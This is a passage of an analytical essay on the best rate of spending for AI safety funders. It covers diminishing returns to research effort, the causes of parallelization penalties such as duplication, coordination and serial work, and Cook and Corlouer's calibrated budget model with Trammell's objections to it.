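At $\eta = 0.3$ the payoff is very flat around the optimum. Any spending rate between 10% and 15% gets within half a percent of the maximum, and a planner who halves or doubles the best rate loses about 5%. Spending only the interest still achieves 93% of the maximum, even with a 10% hazard.

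Mistaking an $\eta$ of 0.3 for 0.9 loses more research than the reverse mistake. A planner who wrongly believes returns are nearly constant spends 55% a year and loses 24% of the achievable research, while one who wrongly believes they diminish steeply loses 14%. The difference grows if the first planner believes returns are exactly constant. If this planner spends the whole budget at a steady pace within one year and $\eta$ is really 0.3, the result is only 22% of what the best plan would achieve. If returns really are constant and a planner spends 12% a year, the result is 71%.

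So under these assumptions, it is safer to wrongly assume some diminishing returns than to wrongly assume constant returns. A planner who can't tell whether $\eta$ is 0.3 or 0.9 could spend about 25% a year and lose at most 6% either way. But this all assumes that the hazard is above the return. If it is below, a planner who believes in constant returns will wait, and risks never doing the research.

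The losses from spending at the wrong rate look larger when measured in money. Trammell calculates how much of the budget a spender would give up to avoid following the wrong rate. By his formula, at $\eta = 0.3$, living off the interest is as bad as losing 21% of the budget, and spending 55% a year is as bad as losing 59%. These figures are much larger than the losses of research because returns diminish so steeply that doubling the budget raises total research by only 23%. The exact schedule therefore matters fairly little to a funder who cares only about the chance of success, but much more to one who wants to get the same result for less money.

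### Funders with different timelines

The derivation assumes one planner controls all the money. With several funders, diminishing returns can spread out total spending even when each funder follows an all-or-nothing schedule.

Trammell analyses two philanthropists who fund the same good and differ only in impatience. Progress depends on their combined spending in each period, so neither wants to pay for a period that the other already funds generously. In the simplest version, both commit to a schedule at the start. However small the difference in their impatience, the impatient funder then pays for everything up to some date and the patient one pays for everything after it.

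The same mathematics applies to two equally patient funders who disagree about timelines, provided each keeps assuming the same constant hazard. For example, suppose they have equal budgets, savings that earn 5% and $\eta = 0.3$, but one believes the hazard is 10% a year and the other believes it is 6%. The funder with shorter timelines spends its whole budget in the first 8.7 years. The other spends nothing during those years, although alone it would spend about 6% of its fund a year from the start.

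If each funder can watch and respond to the other, there are many possible equilibria. Trammell argues that the most natural one still has a single handover but favors the impatient funder. That funder can spend faster because it knows the other will pay for later years. In the example, the handover comes after 6.3 years instead of 8.7, and total spending drops abruptly at that point. A large funder that isn't spending yet may therefore believe in strong diminishing returns and expect others to cover the early years.

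### Whether effort ever falls to zero

Under the rule $S' = x^{\eta}$, effort may become very small but never reaches zero. The marginal product $\eta x^{\eta-1}$ grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero, so a small enough amount of effort in an otherwise empty year is always worth its cost. This follows from the power function and is probably too strong for real research. At $\eta = 0.3$, for example, the first 1% of a year's spending produces a quarter of that year's progress.

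A function can have diminishing returns without this property. For example, let

$$S' = a\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{x}{a}\right).$$

The first unit of effort adds one unit of progress, as under constant returns, and by the time effort reaches $a$ a further unit adds only half as much. Equating marginal values across dates now gives

$$x(t) = a\left(\frac{W(t)}{\mu}-1\right) \text{ when } W(t) > \mu, \qquad x(t) = 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

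The cutoff $\mu$ works as it does for the linear planner under a cap, except that effort increases gradually from zero as $W$ rises above $\mu$ instead of jumping to the cap.

In the rising-hazard example with a budget of 100 and $a = 200$, the planner waits a little over a year before spending anything, builds up to about 32 a year in year 5, and stops shortly before year 9. A planner facing diminishing returns may therefore spend nothing at first, as long as the early units of effort have a limited payoff.

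Under the power rule, a small fund and a large one spend the same share each year, but under the logarithmic rule the share depends on the size of the fund. With $a = 10$, a return of 5% and a constant hazard of 10%, a fund of 100 following the logarithmic rule starts at about 16 a year and runs out after 19 years. A fund of 10 starts at 3.7 a year, more than a third of its money, and runs out after a little over six years. A small fund never spends enough in a year for returns to diminish much, so its schedule is closer to the one for constant returns. If safety research has returns of this kind, a tiny field would have more reason than a well-funded one to concentrate its effort in a short period.

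Economists' models of business investment also allow for idle periods. In Lucas and Prescott's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1971), each extra unit that a firm invests in a period adds less capacity than the one before. The firm invests until the last unit is worth just what it costs, and it invests nothing if even the first unit is worth less than it costs.

*Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) makes the opposite assumption. In its model, a project succeeds when accumulated progress reaches a target. Random shocks push progress forwards or backwards, and a worker's effort sets its average pace. The cost of effort is proportional to its square, so doubling the pace takes four times the money, which is the same as $\eta = 0.5$. A very slow pace costs almost nothing per unit of progress, and in the benchmark case, where the employer can observe the effort, the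 pace is zero only when the employer gives up on the project.

While the project continues, the pace rises on average at the interest rate, because the costs come immediately and the reward comes only at the end. With no deadline, the formula for safety research gives the same growth rate at $\eta = 0.5$. The gradual schedule that diminishing returns produce can therefore still rise steeply.

### Penalties on changing the level of effort

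A schedule can also be gradual because expansion itself has costs, which economists call adjustment costs. Hamermesh and Pfann (1996), in *Adjustment Costs in Factor Demand*, explain firms' slow responses to changed conditions by the costs of changing the amount of an input, such as the costs of recruiting and training staff or rearranging work around them. These costs end once a team stops growing, however large it is, whereas a parallelization penalty reduces a large team's productivity for as long as it stays large.

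The investment literature can obscure this difference because its adjustment costs fall on investment, which is both a change in the capital stock and a level of spending. Robert Lucas's *Adjustment Costs and the Theory of Supply* (1967) set out to build the "fixity" of capital into a firm's decisions. Later models commonly did so by making fast investment disproportionately expensive. Groth (2017), in *Fixed capital investment and Tobin's q*, compares adding a wing to a factory in three months with adding it over a year. If monthly installation costs rise with the square of the pace, halving the time doubles the total installation cost.

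To apply this to research, we have to decide which stock corresponds to the factory. If it is the knowledge stock, the extra effort needed to build it quickly is exactly a parallelization penalty, because under $S' = x^{\eta}$, growing at pace $v$ takes effort $v^{1/\eta}$. If it is the research workforce, the penalty applies to hiring quickly, not to having many people already at work.

These two costs produce schedules of different shapes. Suppose progress is proportional to effort, so that there is no parallelization penalty, but changing effort at the rate $x'$ costs an extra $\tfrac{c}{2}(x')^2$ a year. This is the quadratic form that most of the literature uses. If the programme ends at date $T$, the best plan satisfies

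$$c\,x'(t) = \int_t^{T} e^{-r(s-t)}\left(\frac{W(s)}{\mu}-1\right)ds.$$

The left side is the marginal cost of expanding faster. The right side is the benefit of having one more unit of capacity from now until the end, minus the cost of running it. Under a parallelization penalty, $W$ today determines effort today, apart from a constant set by the budget. Here, future values of $W$ determine how fast effort changes, and the level of effort depends on the capacity already built.

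With a budget of 100, a return of 5% and a hazard of 10%, a planner who faces adjustment costs ($c/2 = 0.42$) and begins with no staff raises spending to a peak of about 11 a year in the seventh year, then cuts it to zero by year 20. About 13% of the budget goes on adjustment costs. With the same return and hazard, a planner who instead faces a parallelization penalty of $\eta = 0.3$ spends 12 a year at first and cuts back steadily from there. Both schedules are smooth, but a planner facing adjustment costs needs to start hiring well before spending peaks.

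The slow winding-down depends on assuming that shrinking costs as much as growing. Hamermesh and Pfann trace the quadratic form to a 1960 study of a paint manufacturer. That study offered it as a first approximation and pointed out that the costs didn't have to be symmetrical, but later writers mostly assumed they were. The accounting studies that Hamermesh and Pfann review suggest, very tentatively, that hiring costs more than letting people go. If letting people go were free, the planner in the example would still build up gradually but would then stop all at once.

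For safety research, the costs of growth could be large. Some of the same studies put the cost of adjusting the workforce at as much as a year's pay for the average worker, and this cost rises steeply with skill. Replacing people who leave is also expensive, but a team of constant size with steady turnover has that expense every year. If each replacement costs the same, turnover makes every researcher more expensive, which gives the planner no reason to spread the work over time.

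When progress disappoints after a sudden expansion, the field may have grown too fast, or it may be too large for the work available at one time. Distinguishing the two would require a period of stable funding afterwards. If output per researcher recovers once the newcomers have settled in, the field grew too fast, and a funder can plan for a large field by building it early. If output per researcher stays low, the field is too large, and the money would do more good in another year.

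## Why doubling the researchers may not double the output

A returns exponent below 1 means that doubling the researchers less than doubles the output, but it doesn't explain why. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the usual explanations: added researchers might duplicate one another's work, or struggle to split valuable research into parts that can run at the same time. Shortages of compute, supervision and talent can have the same effect. The cause matters to a funder because a gradual schedule avoids only some of these losses. A simple test for each loss is whether it would be smaller with ten people working for ten years than with a hundred people working for one year.

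### Duplication

Suppose a problem has 100 equally promising approaches. Each researcher can test one per period, and picks it at random without knowing what the others have picked. The chance that $n$ researchers all miss a given approach is $0.99^n$, so the expected number of distinct approaches they test is

$$D(n) = 100\,(1-0.99^{\,n}).$$

If each researcher independently picks one of 100 approaches at random, ten researchers test an average of 9.6 distinct approaches and a hundred test 63. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) simulated a similar process as random throws at a dartboard with 100 cells, and counted about 36 duplicates per hundred throws.

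If ten researchers instead work for ten periods, share their results after each period, and choose only untried approaches, they test about 90 different ones. Most of the loss disappears because they duplicate one another only when they choose at the same time.

In this model, the exponent falls as the number of researchers grows. Adding 1% more researchers raises the number of approaches tested by 0.95% when there are ten researchers, 0.58% when there are a hundred, and 0.31% when there are two hundred. A small field could therefore have nearly constant returns while a crowded one working on the same list of problems does not.

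Real researchers probably overlap more than random choice implies. *The simple economics of research portfolios* notes that many ways of approaching scientific problems are public knowledge, so people working independently may well pick the same one. If half of the hundred researchers choose among ten fashionable approaches and the rest choose among the other 90, the whole group covers 48 approaches instead of 63. *Academia x Industry* (2026) warns of similar overlap when several groups use AI research agents to optimise the same type of program. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three parallel laboratories of AI agents wrote 120 papers and finished only slightly ahead of a single laboratory that wrote 40.

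But a repeated attempt has some value if the first one could have failed through bad luck or poor execution. If every approach is workable but a single attempt succeeds only half the time, a hundred researchers choosing at random succeed with 39 approaches on average, compared with 50 if each takes a different one. Duplication then reduces output by 21% instead of 37%.

### Obstruction

People can also slow one another down when they work on entirely different tasks. Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on managing software projects, notes that a team of $n$ people has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs who may need to coordinate. A team of two has one such pair, a team of three has three, and a team of four has six.

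Suppose each link takes up 1% of both people's time. The team's output is then

$$n\,\big[1-0.01\,(n-1)\big].$$

Ten people produce 9.1 units a year and fifty produce 25.5, which is about the most a team of any size can produce. A hundred people produce 1 unit a year, the same as one person working alone, while ten people working for ten years produce 91 units in total.

A hundred people would not normally all communicate with one another. *Combinatorial Explosion of Communication Channels*, a page of course notes from Northeastern University, recommends dividing a project into subprojects whose managers handle most of the communication between them. If ten teams of ten have links only within each team and among the ten leaders, the number of links falls from 4,950 to 495 and output rises from 1 to 90. This works only if the teams can mostly do without one another. *Exploring Parallel Development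 in the Context of Agile Acquisition* (Drezner and Simpson, 2017) describes an approach to weapons development that deliberately creates this independence, for example by separating work on the software architecture from work on the applications that will run on it. Brooks thought that programming a large system could not be divided this way, even approximately. A research field made up of separate laboratories is already largely divided this way, so obstruction is a greater worry for one huge safety project than for the field as a whole.

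Brooks is better known for a law that he admitted was outrageously oversimplified: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." In his example, three people have four months to do twelve person-months of work, and the first quarter of it takes them two months instead of one. With nine person-months of work and two months left, the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them, which leaves two people working. Dividing the work among five people also undoes some of what the team has finished. At the end of that month, the five trained people have one month to do substantially more than seven person-months of work. The project finishes as late as it would have without the extra people.

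Much of this loss is temporary and ends once the newcomers know the work. Comparisons of large and small teams are better evidence of how much output is lost to communication in the long run. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) analysed 201 open-source software projects on GitHub. Doubling the number of developers was associated with 22% to 30% less output per developer, after adjusting for how much they edited one another's code, so total output rose by 40% to 56%.

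This may overstate the obstruction. The researchers counted everyone who contributed code within 42 weeks as a team member, and large projects may attract more occasional contributors, who lower the average without slowing anyone down. The results can also depend on the software used to extract the data. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated three studies of code repositories with four such tools, and in one study the differences between tools were large enough to change the overall conclusion.

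### Serial order

Some research cannot begin until other research has finished. Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, made a similar argument about computers. About 40% of the instructions they executed were data housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. He argued that even if engineers could halve that share, housekeeping alone would limit the gain from parallel processing to a factor of five to seven.

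His paper contains no equations, but Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the formula that now bears his name. If a fraction $s$ of the work must happen in sequence and $N$ workers share the rest equally, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/N}.$$

When $s = 0.3$, ten workers are 2.7 times as fast as one, twenty are 3.0 times as fast, and no number of workers is more than 3.3 times as fast. On a single long project of this kind, a hundred people working for one year achieve what one person would in 3.3 years, while ten people working for ten years achieve what one person would in 27.

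The funder can reduce this waste by moving idle researchers to other projects, but the time limit is harder to avoid. If a project would take one person ten years, and three of those years are work that must be done in sequence, it can't finish in less than three years however many people work on it. So the need to do some work in sequence also affects when research has to start, as Ord noted.

Gustafson objected that people with more processors usually solve a bigger problem in the same time, rather than the same problem faster. The parallel part of the work then grows while the sequential part barely changes. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three applications, with sequential shares of 0.4% to 0.8%, on 1,024 processors. The formula predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but they measured speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on problems that grew with the number of processors.

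By the same reasoning, ten researchers who spend 30% of their time on sequential work could do 7.3 times as much as one researcher in the same period, provided there is enough more parallel work for them to do. How much sequential work limits progress in AI safety therefore depends on what kind of research the field needs. Extra researchers can test a hundred more models for deception at almost full efficiency, but they may do little to speed up a theory in which each result depends on the previous one.

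### Fixed complements

Researchers need resources such as computing power, and the supply may not grow when the number of researchers does. Suppose a computing cluster can support 50 researchers at a time and anyone beyond that has nothing to do. A hundred people working for one year then produce 50 researcher-years of work, while ten people working for ten years produce 100, because the cluster is available every year. But if the funder has a fixed total of computing time, spreading its use over ten years does not increase it.

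Researchers can usually substitute for compute to some extent. If output is the square root of the product of researchers and compute, doubling the researchers alone raises output by 41%, while doubling both doubles it. A funder who can buy both may therefore face constant returns, even though each has an exponent of 0.5. An input that nobody can expand becomes more important as the others grow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes this point about automated AI research, where tasks that improve slowly take up a growing share of the effective cost and eventually determine the overall pace.

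A shortage of mentors is a special case because the researchers they train can become mentors too. If ten mentors can each train four people, and training takes three years, the field has 50 potential mentors after three years and 250 after six. Money for another thousand trainees would be mostly wasted in the first year, but a funder who trained nobody until year six would still have only ten mentors. The shortage is therefore a reason to start early and grow gradually.

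Reviewers can delay work long before they run out of time. The blog post *Work Is Work* applies Kingman's formula, a standard result from queueing theory, to people waiting for one shared resource. If that resource is busy a fraction $\rho$ of the time, the average wait is proportional to $\rho/(1-\rho)$. If a reviewer is busy 45% of the time, doubling submissions makes the average wait eleven times as long. The reviewer still gets through twice as many papers, but other researchers have to choose their next projects before they see the results, which makes duplication worse.

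### Talent

A field that expands quickly may have to hire less productive people. Suppose the best available researcher produces 1 unit a year and each further hire produces 0.01 units less than the one before. The best ten produce 9.55 units a year, but the best hundred produce only 50.5. If the best ten are available every year, employing them for ten years yields 95.5 units.

This comparison favours the gradual schedule only because money is limited. The hundredth person doesn't make the first ten less productive, so a funder with money to spare should hire both groups. The comparison also assumes that the best ten will stay for a decade. If they are likely to leave the field soon, waiting wastes the years they could have contributed.

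Even if all researchers are equally good, hiring more of them may push up pay. Suppose ten researchers cost 1 unit each per year and the wage rises in proportion to the number hired, so that twenty cost 2 each. Spending 100 in a single year then pays for about 32 researcher-years, while spending 10 a year for ten years pays for 100. The extra money goes to researchers who would have worked for less, so it is a loss to the funder but not necessarily to society. Over several years, higher pay should also draw more people into the field, which reduces the loss.

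### The case for parallel work

These arguments can make simultaneous research seem more wasteful than it is. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a memorandum for the research organisation RAND, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects when the technical advance sought is large, the best design is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

Scherer retells a numerical example from Nelson's 1961 article. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 the design is good, and finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. Scherer adds a serial plan, which tests one prototype at a time, stops at the first good one, and accepts the third whatever its quality. The last column of the table applies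 an arrival hazard of 10% a year to these plans, as if the aircraft were a piece of safety research.

| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Chance of finishing before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 62% |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 66% |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 68% |
| Up to three in turn | 80.4 | 65.7 | 59% |

The second prototype saves time and money, even though the air force throws one of the two away. It costs $10 million and saves an expected $12 million in later development. A third saves only about $7 million more and a fourth about $4 million, so returns diminish here too, but only after the second prototype has paid for itself. Building prototypes one at a time is the cheapest plan because an early success makes the rest unnecessary, but it is also the most likely to miss the deadline.

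In other calculations, Scherer found that splitting trials between two periods captured most of this saving. It was much more profitable than running them all at once, and splitting them among three or four periods added little. When each project had a 5% chance of success and the planner wanted a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods, the cheapest schedule was 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 projects. The number rises because the planner is likely to need the later projects only if the earlier ones fail. He also found that learning from failed projects strengthens the case for working in sequence, and learning between simultaneous projects the case for working in parallel.

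Nelson's cost saving depends on a cheap early test that separates good designs from bad ones. If nobody can tell which safety method works until advanced AI arrives, trying several still provides insurance, but funders won't know which expensive projects to drop.

Specialisation can even make returns increase. Suppose a project needs two skills that each take six months to learn. Over two years, a researcher working alone spends a year learning and a year doing research. If two researchers learn one skill each, they each have 18 months left for research, so doubling the number of people triples the research time, before subtracting the time they spend coordinating.

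Better coordination could also remove most duplication without any delay. If a hundred researchers divided up the 100 approaches in advance, they would test them all in one period. This is easier when one funder supports everyone, and when researchers can list the approaches before they start. Competing organisations may not want to share their plans. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* accepts that uncertainty justifies some duplication, but shows in a simple model that competing firms may duplicate far more than is useful.

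### Periods and units

The length of the period affects the measured exponent because some of these losses are temporary. In Brooks's example, raising the team from three people to five cuts the first month's output from three person-months to two. Over a year, the larger team would complete 57 person-months and the smaller one 36, ignoring the time spent on communication and redividing the work. The expansion therefore reduces output by a third over a month but increases it by 58% over a year, close to the 67% increase in staff. A longer period also gives a funder time to buy computers and train mentors.

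Using up easy discoveries has the opposite effect. In the earlier model, progress equals effort divided by the existing stock of knowledge. If the stock starts at 10 and effort is 10 a year, doubling the effort raises progress by 99% over the first month but by only 69% over the first decade. Someone who compared decades would estimate an exponent of about 0.76, although the true $\eta$ is 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites this as a reason the exponent is hard to estimate for the whole economy. It also suggests that a growing population of AI researchers might take on the most parallelizable tasks first. The exponent would then fall as the population grew, regardless of the period measured.

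The length of the period also affects how far a parallelization penalty should stretch a schedule. Ten researchers who each finish a test every five weeks and share the results immediately get through ten rounds in a year. They can avoid most duplication within that year, so the risk of duplication gives a funder little reason to spread the same work over a decade. A shortage of mentors is a much better reason to do so, because it takes years to ease.

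The exponent also depends on whether the input is measured in money or people. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an exponent of 0.4 for labour in software research and assumes that 1% more money brings in 0.35% more labour. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.35 gives an exponent of 0.14 for money. Doubling the researchers therefore raises progress by 32%, but doubling the budget raises it by only 10%. When researchers are short of compute, however, a budget that buys both people and machines may have a higher exponent than a count of people alone.

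Cook and Corlouer's exponent applies to money, so an estimate based on numbers of researchers needs converting before it can be used in Cook and Corlouer's equation. Confusing GATE's two exponents would change the best spending rate only from about 11% to about 13% of the remaining fund a year, if savings earn 5% and the arrival hazard is 10%. The mistake matters much more for predicting what a larger budget would achieve.

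## Calibrated models of a funder's budget

In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer published the most explicit model of philanthropic spending on AI safety. The model's single funder can spend money on research and on influence over AI developers, which it might gain through personal contacts or by getting laws passed.

### Money, research and influence

Let $x$ be effort in research, $y$ spending on influence, and $I$ the stock of influence. The three stocks change as follows:

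$$M' = rM - x - y, \qquad S' = x^{\eta}S^{\alpha} + \lambda S, \qquad I' = y^{\eta_I}I^{\alpha_I}c(t) + \lambda_I I.$$

As before, $\eta$ measures the within-period penalty and $\alpha$ measures the effect of the existing stock. A negative $\lambda$ means old research loses value. Influence follows the same pattern, except that the factor $c(t)$ falls over time as more groups compete to influence the same developers.

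Research and influence combine into what Cook and Corlouer call preparedness, $P$, which determines the chance of success $Q$ if AI arrives now:

$$P = \big(\gamma S^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)I^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l(P-P_0)}}.$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets the relative importance of research, and $\rho$ sets how easily one stock can replace the other. The success function is an S-shaped logistic curve that reaches 50% when $P = P_0$. Each extra unit of preparedness multiplies the odds of success by $e^l$. The funder maximises the chance of success averaged over possible arrival dates, with a discount for other catastrophes.

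No formula solves this system, so Cook and Corlouer use a numerical solver to find a path that satisfies the Hamiltonian conditions, starts from today's stocks and runs out of money at the final date. Because the success function is S-shaped, a path can meet all these conditions without being the best one, a problem Dixit, Mirrlees and Stern described for increasing returns. Cook and Corlouer search further to avoid such paths, but warn that they may not always find the best schedule.

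### Five minutes per input

Cook supplied the inputs, and Corlouer did not necessarily endorse them. Cook reported spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more."

| Input | Cook's guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Money committed at the start | $4 billion | $1 billion to $15 billion |
| Growth of unspent money, at first | 20% a year | 5% to 40% |
| Growth of unspent money, eventually | 8.5% a year | 3% to 15% |
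| Returns exponent for research | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Returns exponent for influence | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Yearly rate at which influence decays | 25% | 15% to 300% |
| Discount for other catastrophes | 2% a year | 0.5% to 5% |

With an exponent of 0.3, a fifth of the research spending produces about 60% of the progress. Cook suggests estimating the exponent from readers' votes on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, or from citations and estimates of individual researchers' output. These data would show how unequal researchers are, and so how much a funder loses by hiring less productive ones. They wouldn't capture most of the loss from researchers duplicating or obstructing each other's work, because they don't show what the same people would have produced in a smaller field.

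Cook's estimate of the starting budget was soon out of date. It was roughly 15% of the wealth of donors in the effective altruism movement, and more than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the next month. Cook later hoped to rerun the model with less money and shorter timelines.

### Between 5% and 35% a year

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for nine cases, combining three median arrival dates with three levels of difficulty. The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend on research and influence together each year from 2022 to 2030. They read these averages off their charts, and their figures for the hard cases vary by a few percentage points from one passage to another.

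| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

They put actual spending at no more than 3% a year and concluded that funders should spend faster. The three timelines have medians about 8, 18 and 28 years after the model's starting date. Ord's 2026 forecast has a median 12 years away, between the first two, so the recommended rate for a funder who shares it and expects medium difficulty would be between 12% and 30% a year.

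Following the best schedule helps less than the differences between these rates might suggest. In most cases it is 5% to 15% better than spending only what the money earns each year. It beats spending a constant 4% a year by 39% with medium difficulty and a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. These gains are relative, so a 15% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to 23%.

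Cook later looked for a spending plan that does well when nearly all the inputs are uncertain. He drew the inputs at random and compared simple rules. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best rule with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards, though he cautioned that he had used few samples. These results still support spending more than funders did in 2022, but the recommended rates are far below 35%, and the best constant rate is close to the 4% baseline that performs so badly in the short-timeline cases.

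A second model in the same post also has an exponent of 0.3 but produces very different schedules. The funder has a stock of resources such as skills, people and trust, which grows at 40% a year at first and can be used up to produce direct work that soon loses its value. If the median arrival date is 2040 or 2050, the funder should use up no more than about 3% of the stock a year in the early years, and only 5% to 10% even if the median is 2030. Use peaks after the most likely arrival date. The success functions in the two models have the same shape, so the schedules differ because of what the funder is saving and how long the results last.

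### What the S-shaped curve does to the schedule

A simpler calculation suggests that diminishing returns to effort are not the main reason for the high spending rates. In the case with medium difficulty and a 2040 median, Cook and Corlouer's forecast implies an arrival hazard that peaks at around 4.5% a year, and the discount for other catastrophes brings the total to 6.5%. With a straight-line success function and $\eta = 0.3$, the closed-form rule gives a spending rate of just under 6% if savings earn 8.5% and less than 1% if they earn 20%, compared with Cook and Corlouer's 12%.

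Part of the gap may come from influence, which becomes more expensive as competition grows. The S-shaped success function probably accounts for much of the rest. Under the closed-form rule, rich and poor funders spend the same share of their money. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder with ten times the central budget spends at a much higher rate than one with a tenth of it. They attribute this mainly to the S-curve, since a rich funder can go straight to the steep middle of the curve while a poor one has to save first.

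The two-year example shows how this can undo the effect of diminishing returns. With square-root progress and a straight-line success function, the best split of the budget of 100 was 61 to 39. Now replace the straight line with

$$Q(S) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(S-S_0)}}.$$

With the same parallelization penalty but $S_0 = 8$, the best plan spends 97 or 98 in year one, which is enough to get well past the steep part that year. It succeeds with probability 99.5%, compared with 88% for the 61–39 split. If the problem is harder, with $S_0 = 14$ and the penalty still unchanged, even spending the whole budget in year one isn't enough, because it produces only 10 units of research. The planner then does best by ignoring the early deadline and spending 50 in each year, which maximises the total stock by the end of year two.

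The same contrast helps to explain the nine cases. Reaching a 50% chance of success takes 5.5 more units of preparedness in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard one. If preparedness consists only of research and nothing decays, spending $100 million a year adds about 4 units a year. At that rate, the funder would reach a 50% chance in less than a year and a half in the easy case and in 16 years in the hard one. Spending ten times as much would only halve these times.

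Cook and Corlouer found a few cases in which the funder should save even though AI will probably arrive soon. In one, the chance of success is only 0.1% today but would rise steeply past a level of preparedness that the funder can reach in a few decades, so the funder effectively gives up on early arrival and prepares for the less likely case of late arrival. They also found cases in which the funder should spend quickly even though the median date for AI's arrival is 2050. In these cases, research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence is becoming expensive or decaying quickly.

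A funder in this model doesn't need a precise forecast, unlike a constant-returns planner near the point where the hazard equals the return. In a December 2022 follow-up post, Cook considered a funder who is unsure whether the median arrival date is 2027 or 2039. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in one of these forecasts barely improved the funder's plan, but switching from near-certainty in one to near-certainty in the other mattered much more.

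### The runs that vary the returns

Cook and Corlouer tested the effect of diminishing returns with two further runs. They lowered the exponents to 0.15 for research and 0.1 for influence in the first, and raised them to 0.45 and 0.3 in the second. The funder spent more slowly in the first run and faster in the second. Neither run came close to constant returns, and the higher research exponent was below the top of Cook's own interval.

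Changing the exponent in these runs also changed how much progress a given budget buys. The model measures money in millions of dollars, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so research spending of $1 million a year buys the same progress whatever the exponent. But at $100 million a year, an exponent of 0.15 gives about 2 units of progress, 0.3 gives about 4, and 0.45 gives about 8. A higher exponent therefore makes research cheaper overall as well as reducing the penalty for doing it quickly. With a straight-line success function the extra productivity would not affect the schedule, but with an S-shaped one it reduces the spending needed to reach the steep part. This may be why weaker diminishing returns led to faster spending in these runs. The closed-form rule gives the opposite result when savings grow faster than the hazard, as they do in the central case. Separating the two effects would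 require rescaling research output in each run so that a typical year's budget bought the same progress.

The runs on "parallel versus serial research", which vary $\alpha$ and leave $\eta$ alone, have a similar problem, because they differ in the overall cost of research as well as in how that cost changes. Cook and Corlouer tried $\alpha = 0.5$, which they call highly parallelizable, and $\alpha = -0.5$, which they call highly serial. With an existing stock of 25 units, moving from 0.5 to −0.5 cuts the progress from a given year's spending by a factor of 25. The funder spent faster in both runs than at $\alpha = 0$. Cook and Corlouer had not expected this for serial research and left it for later work.

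### Trammell's objections

Philip Trammell, who had modelled two philanthropists funding the same good, commented on the post after what he described as a quick skim. He thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone who could allocate the entire AI safety budget, but that the model contained mistakes large enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable.

Cook's main example concerned what he and Corlouer call a fire alarm, a late warning from which the funder learns exactly when AI will arrive. In the version they ran, the funder can then spend a tenth of its remaining money over six months. Cook expected research in this period to go badly because of panic, secrecy, and the fact that only a few people inside the leading laboratory would have the necessary information. He therefore lowered the research exponent from 0.3 to 0.05 and the influence exponent from 0.2 to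 0.1.

Trammell pointed out that the value of money after the warning, relative to money before it, then depends on the units. The calculation below compares progress before and after the warning. It ignores the effect of the existing stock and assumes that the funder spends $100 million a year on research.

| Unit of money | Progress before the warning | Progress after the warning | After as a share of before |
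|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 251 | 2.5 | 1% |
| Millions of dollars | 4.0 | 1.3 | 32% |
| Billions of dollars | 0.50 | 0.89 | 178% |

These rows differ only in their units. When the exponent is constant, a change of units multiplies all research by the same factor, and the modeller can adjust the success function to match. When the exponent differs between two periods, the factor does too, so no single adjustment works for both. If spending is measured in billions of dollars, the lower exponent makes late research more productive, which is the opposite of what Cook intended.

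Cook replied that the error doesn't affect the main results, which assume no spending after a warning. He added that the model measures money in millions of dollars and starts with thousands of millions, which should keep the lower exponent from having the reverse effect. This answers the worst version of the problem, but the 32% in the table still depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Cook's proposal to keep the same exponent throughout and multiply late research by a constant, giving $kx^{\eta}$, would fix this. He later called the late-warning part "subtly problematic" and wrote that he had not computed corrected results.

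This objection therefore undermines the results about late warnings, but not the headline range of 5% to 35%. Cook and Corlouer reported that a six-month warning raised the funder's expected success by 36%, and that a year-long one, with a fifth of the money available, raised it by 56%. They were also surprised to find that the prospect of a warning made it optimal to spend faster beforehand. When Cook later discussed the error, he expected the opposite effect if there were many good opportunities after a warning. His random-input calculation also includes late spending, but it should avoid the units error because it uses the same returns before and after the warning.

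Trammell also objected that the AI safety budget has more than one owner. A funder who controls only part of it has to consider how the others will respond, and the problem becomes a game that is hard to solve once it includes many realistic details. Cook agreed that this was fair. The project had started with work on preventing AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, which has roughly one large funder, and he accepted that assuming a single funder fits the wider field less well. He still thought the assumption worked well enough, because the funders share a goal and their spending probably doesn't change how AI laboratories behave.

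Cook and Corlouer said a related omission is probably the model's biggest weakness. The model has no term for research that other people would do anyway. Leaving this research out is harmless if others do little of it, but if they do a great deal, the funder's schedule hardly matters. A funder between these extremes needs a forecast of everyone else's spending, but the model doesn't use one.

### Saving under constant returns

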